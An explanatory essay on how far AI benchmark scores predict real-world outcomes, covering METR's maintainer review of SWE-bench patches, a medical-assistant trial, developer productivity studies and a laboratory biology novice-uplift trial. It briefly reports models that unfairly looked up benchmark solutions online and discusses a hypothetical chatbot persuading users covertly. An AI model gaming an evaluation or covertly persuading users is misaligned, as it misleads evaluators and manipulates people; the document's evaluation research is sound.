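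Using results on tested tasks to predict performance on untested ones assumes that the relationship between the two will hold for the next system. This is reasonable if developers build that system in much the same way as earlier ones. It becomes doubtful if they start training toward the tested tasks, since that can raise scores on those tasks without changing performance on the untested ones. The drugs in the CAST trial similarly suppressed irregular heartbeats without preventing deaths.

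Past results can also be a better guide to how models will rank on new tasks than to the scores they will get. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs for ImageNet, a benchmark for identifying what is in a picture, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. The researchers found little evidence of overfitting to the old photographs and thought the new ones were probably slightly harder. The old scores were therefore useful for choosing a model, but they overstated how accurate it would be on the new photographs.

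Predictions that work across all systems may be of little use for choosing among the best. Suppose scores on a benchmark and on the target tasks both have a standard deviation of 10 points and correlate at 0.8. Predictions of the target scores will typically be off by about 6 points. If a buyer considers only leading systems, whose benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the predicted differences between them are smaller than the typical error, and the correlation within that group is only about 0.37.

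Hardy and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they re-ranked the leaderboard's models by estimated general ability, adjusting for who contributed each model and how it was trained. The old and new rankings correlated at 0.86, but only one model from the original top 1% stayed there. The adjustment may have removed some effects of contributors' real skill, so the new ranking is not necessarily better.

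### Why agreement on one task says little about another

Agreement among several outcome measures on the same attempts rules out some scoring errors, but it can't show what would have happened on other tasks, because every measure reflects the same system-by-task variance. In the example with 50 tasks, the coefficient would reach only 0.85 even with perfect scoring and unlimited attempts. With extra measures of a single attempt at each task, it would stay below 0.85, because they can remove only the part of the residual that comes from scoring.

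The 0.85 also applies only to new tasks from the same source. For tasks of a different kind, an evaluator needs evidence of a shared mechanism or a track record, and agreement between measures provides neither. Owen and colleagues could have scored the practised tasks by speed, accuracy or the level each person reached, but the volunteers would still have remembered only 0.03 more digits, whichever of these improved.

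## Do AI test results carry over to work outside the test?

AI test results carry over best to new tasks of the same kind that are marked in the same way. They carry over less well when a stricter judge marks the work, and in several trials they poorly predicted what people achieved with an AI system's help. A ranking, a level of performance or a trend can each hold outside the test even when the other two don't.

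### New photographs for an old test

Benjamin Recht and colleagues' test of ImageNet models on new photographs is a favourable case, because the models kept their ranking even though their accuracy fell. Gains on the old photographs also went with slightly larger gains on the new ones, so years of progress did not come only from tuning models to one set of pictures. The team found the same pattern with CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, where accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

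Even the drop in accuracy may be largely due to how the new photographs were chosen. Recht's team asked online workers whether each candidate photograph matched its label, and chose photographs that workers had accepted about as often as the old ones. Each acceptance rate came from a limited number of workers, so some difficult photographs looked easy by chance and were included. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured the rates again and corrected for this. After the correction, about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

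Here only the photographs changed. Each model still had to choose a label, and the scoring rule was the same.

### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests to decide whether an AI system has fixed a bug in open-source software. In a real project, a fix also has to satisfy the maintainers, who decide what goes into the software. In March 2026, METR compared the two standards in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. A "PR", or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it means accepting it.

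Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches (changes to the code) by five AI systems released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch. In the main analysis, the maintainers judged only patches that had passed the automatic tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected. A small check supported this shortcut: the tests had wrongly failed an acceptable patch on only 1 of 27 problems.

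Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted in the past. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, so METR divided the AI systems' acceptance rates by 0.68. For example, a rate of 34% becomes a score of 50%. On this scale, the AI systems' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their automatic scores, with a standard error of 2.7.

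The scaling assumes that maintainers turn down good AI patches as often as good human ones. That may be wrong, but without any scaling the gap is larger, at 35 points. The gap also appeared in all three projects, at 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest.

The gap also remained when METR changed the outcome measure. Maintainers had estimated how close each patch was to being acceptable, and METR counted a patch as a success if it was at least 80% of the way there. About 85% of the human patches met this easier standard. The AI systems' scores were still only about half their automatic scores, so maintainers' strictness about final details does not explain the gap.

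The evidence about the trend is much weaker. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the systems that had been the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The second estimate is compatible with acceptance rising much more slowly or considerably faster than the automatic score. In scikit-learn, acceptance appeared to rise faster.

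A blog post, Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, goes further and argues that acceptance had not improved at all for over a year. The author left out each system in turn and predicted its acceptance rate from the others. A flat line had a smaller average squared error (0.0100) than a rising one (0.0129). But five systems are too few to settle this. If they had come out at equal intervals, with rates that scattered around the true trend by 8 points, a flat line would tend to have the smaller error unless acceptance had risen by about 14 points over the whole period.

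Acceptance rates can also fail to show real improvement. Maintainers accepted barely more patches from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of Opus's patches failed only on code quality, whereas Sonnet's had failed the automatic tests.

METR converted both sets of results into 50% time horizons, which ranked some models differently. Claude 4.5 Sonnet came first under both standards, with 50 minutes by the automatic tests and 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. GPT-5 was second by the tests, at 39 minutes, but joint last by the maintainers' decisions, at 2 minutes. METR also found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models. The horizons are rough estimates because most tasks are of similar length.

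METR does not conclude that the systems could not write acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. METR asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI systems. But maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the 68% too high and the scaled gap too wide.

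METR's *Research Update*, an earlier and smaller study, suggests how much work such patches leave for people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, and 38% of its attempts passed tests written by the maintainers. METR staff then reviewed 15 patches, four of which had passed, and found none ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests, and most had poor documentation or formatting. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a passing patch, compared with 1.3 hours to do the average task from scratch. These rough figures suggest that a passing patch could save most of the work even when it isn't ready to merge.

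### Newer coding systems

METR's *Notes* lists no update up to 16 November 2026 that repeats the maintainer study with newer systems. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark of 150 tasks that Lu, Pan and colleagues built with open-source maintainers (*Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). For each task, a maintainer wrote down what a patch must do to be acceptable. A patch that fails any essential requirement scores zero, and other patches earn points for quality.

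One task asks for a new function to print a program's warnings, and the maintainer made it an essential requirement that all warnings go through it. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The output is identical, so an ordinary test would pass. But if somebody later changed where the function sends its warnings, the lines would end up in different places.

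Lu and colleagues published scores for the 50 hardest tasks, the 100 hardest and all 150. Subtraction gives approximate scores for three separate groups of 50:

| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 50 | 87% | 79% | 8 |
| Middle 50 | 55% | 28% | 27 |
| Hardest 50 | 13.4% | 3.8% | 9.6 |

These two systems rank in the same order in each group, but a buyer could conclude that Kimi K2.6, the best open model in the comparison, is nearly as good or far behind, depending on the difficulty of the work. The figures are approximate because Lu and colleagues reported each model at its best reasoning setting for that set of tasks.

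FrontierCode does not show whether the gap METR found has narrowed, because it does not provide both an automatic score and a maintainer's decision for the same patches. Instead, maintainers wrote the criteria in advance, and a language model judges whether patches meet some of them. The benchmark comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a later revision gave a score of zero to runs in which the model unfairly looked up solutions online, and Cognition has since moved to version 2.0.

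Maintainers' decisions are an imperfect measure of whether code works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied proposed fixes for slow software. Projects merged 41% of the fixes by AI agents and 80% of those by humans. The researchers measured the effect of 30 merged fixes and found that 18 delivered the improvement by the study's criterion, while 9 brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Tests were included with 28 of the fixes, but in 17 cases they also passed on the unfixed code, so passing them was no evidence that the fix had worked.

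The gap between 41% and 80% also depends heavily on the outcome measure, because many human developers merged their own fixes. If we count only fixes that somebody other than the author merged, the rates are 39% for agents and 35% for humans, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Medical advice with a user in between

In a maintainer study, the AI system does the same work whichever standard is used to judge it. A task in which the system has to help a person differs more, because the result then depends on what the person asks and what they do with the answer.

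Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*). Each participant read a description of a patient, then named the medical conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

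When given the full description, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Second, users often left the relevant condition out of their final answer. The models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and users were not much better at picking out the correct ones.

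The choice of outcome affects how bad the result looks. The models alone identified the right next step in 56.3% of cases and their users did so in fewer than 44.2%, but the users did no worse than the control group. A health service would conclude that the models made no difference if it cares only about whether people go to the right place, but that they did harm if it wants people to understand their symptoms.

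Bean and colleagues also found that two tests without human participants predicted neither how often people succeeded nor which scenarios they found difficult. The first test scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while its users scored below 20%, and overall the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated. The second test replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

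The ranking of the three models is less clear. When tested alone, Llama 3 was the most accurate, at 99.2%, and Command R+ the least, at 90.8%. In conversations, Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, but the differences between models were within the margins of error.

The models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. Participants were acting out a written scenario for a small payment, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully or take the advice more seriously. Better models could ask more questions and reduce the first loss of information. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether models that score higher on medical tests would get better results with users, and finding out would require a new trial.

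### Developers who thought they were faster

People's own impressions are another tempting substitute for measuring the real outcome. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared developers' impressions with recorded times. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks on software they had worked on for an average of five years. The study randomly allowed or disallowed AI tools for each task. The developers then recorded the time they spent, including time on changes after review.

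| Estimate | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Recorded times | 19% more |

The 95% interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. The developers wrongly expected AI to speed them up, although they judged reasonably well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6.

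Becker and colleagues report a similar slowdown when they measured time in other ways. A measure of output could have given the opposite impression, because developers wrote 47% more lines of code, relative to the forecast size of the task, when they could use AI. Earlier studies that counted lines of code or submitted changes found that AI raised output by 14% to 51%. Those figures may be accurate, but a longer program is not necessarily better, and a developer can split one job into several submissions. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by defining the tasks before deciding who could use AI.

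At the time, leading systems could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without help. METR suggests that its later maintainer study makes the slowdown a little less surprising, since code that passes the tests may still need a lot of correction. The slowdown may also be specific to the setting, in which experts worked on large, mature projects with high standards and were slowed more on tasks they knew better.

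In August 2025, METR began a larger experiment with newer tools. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for ten developers from the original study (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for 47 new recruits (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out the possibility that AI had no effect. But the estimate for the original developers had changed from a slowdown to a speedup.

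METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part withheld some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made participants choosier. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where developers expected AI to help most.

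Some evidence suggests that these expectations were partly right. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large benefit. The missing tasks could change the overall figure considerably. If AI saved 6% of the time on the tasks in the experiment and would have saved 50% on missing tasks that make up a fifth of all the work, the overall saving would be 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 15%.

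The original finding that AI slowed developers down is therefore sound for early 2025 but should not be applied to later tools. METR believes that AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026 than in early 2025, but its data give only very weak evidence of how much.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Researchers who study AI misuse worry that AI could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. Language models do well on written biology tests, so *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they also help novices in a real laboratory. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work on five tasks that model the process of producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading language models.

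The preregistered primary outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of 76 without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to rule out a benefit from AI. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, and a trial of this size would probably have missed a doubling of the success rate.

The secondary outcomes were more favourable to AI. For cell culture, the most commonly completed of the core tasks, they were:

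| People included | With AI | Internet only | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Those who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The result for regular attenders is statistically significant on its own, but it is one of several the researchers tested. With four individual tasks, a Bonferroni correction would require a *p*-value of 0.0125 or less. Choosing people by their attendance could also have biased the comparison, although the two groups lost almost equal numbers of people (13 and 12).

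Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on all but the last step of molecular cloning. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people who complete an early step are more likely to reach the later ones. A statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps gave an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task. A second model, which combined the tasks, estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing the results, so it is best treated as a reason to run a larger trial.

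The outcomes together suggest that AI helped people start and make progress but did not clearly help them finish. A plausible reason is that, in the transcripts, the models gave usable instructions for cell culture but often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials for molecular cloning. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any one model.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger benefit on written and computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, they gave novices questions and programming problems from eight sets of biology tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

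The two studies used models from about the same period, so newer AI does not explain the difference. Their participants and scoring differed, and a ratio of accuracies is not directly comparable with a ratio of completed tasks. Still, answering a question about a procedure requires much less than carrying it out with unfamiliar equipment. The computer-based study also had just 57 participants, only ten of whom completed the written and multiple-choice tasks. The most cautious reading is that the direction of the benefit may carry over from the computer to the laboratory, but its size does not.

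Even on computer-based tasks, the models working alone often did better than novices using them, as in the medical trial. A model's own score can therefore be a poor guide to what its users will achieve in either field.

Luca Righetti, an author of the laboratory trial, wrote for METR (2026) that the result surprised most experts and skilled forecasters and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The trial also established how well novices do without AI, which had been in dispute. It used models from mid-2025, and a trial with current ones could produce a different result.

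### Open and covert persuasion

The size of an effect could also change if people encountered the AI system differently, even if the system's ability stayed the same. Suppose researchers find that one conversation with a chatbot that openly argues for an economic policy moves opinion by 10 points. They still do not know how far opinion would move if the chatbot argued covertly, and only when a user raised the subject.

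Users might be less on their guard against a covert chatbot, but they might also encounter far fewer arguments. A trial that compared the two situations would measure the same opinion in both, but it could not separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of the amount of persuasion unless researchers varied each independently.

### Predicting success on unseen tasks

Performance on new tasks may still be predictable despite the failures in the medical and laboratory trials. An average score leaves out information about why a system succeeded or failed, and predictions can improve when researchers keep that information. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou et al., 2025) introduces a way to do this. Of the three ways to connect tested and untested tasks, this method is closest to an argument from a shared mechanism.

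One method uses 18 rubrics to rate what a question demands, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge it needs. A language model applies the rubrics, so researchers can rate thousands of questions. They then look at how an AI system's success rate falls as each demand rises. The system's ability on each rubric's scale is the level at which it succeeds about half the time, and these abilities together form its profile.

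An invented example with two scales shows why a profile can be more useful than an average:

| | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| System A's ability | 4 | 2 |
| System B's ability | 2 | 4 |
| Demands of a logic puzzle | 3 | 1 |
| Demands of a question about rare diseases | 1 | 3 |

The two systems could have the same average score on a test that mixes both kinds of question. But an evaluator can use their profiles to predict, before either system has seen the new questions, that A will probably solve the puzzle and fail the question about diseases, and that B will probably do the reverse.

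Zhou and colleagues tested the approach with 15 language models and 63 tasks. They trained a predictor to estimate, from a question's ratings, whether a given model would answer it correctly. It outperformed predictors that used the question's text without the ratings, by the widest margin on tasks and benchmarks left out of the training. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between two average scores, because it requires predicting which questions a model will get right. Researchers can also add up the predictions for individual questions to forecast a model's overall success on a new set, and compare them between models to forecast their ranking.

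The new tasks in this test were still questions with answers that could be marked right or wrong. The ratings describe what a question demands of the model, so they leave out whether a patient will mention the important symptom or a maintainer will dislike the code. Evaluators could try to extend the rubrics to such things, for example by rating how much a task depends on asking the user for missing information. They would then need trials with real users to check whether those ratings predict the failures that Bean and colleagues found.
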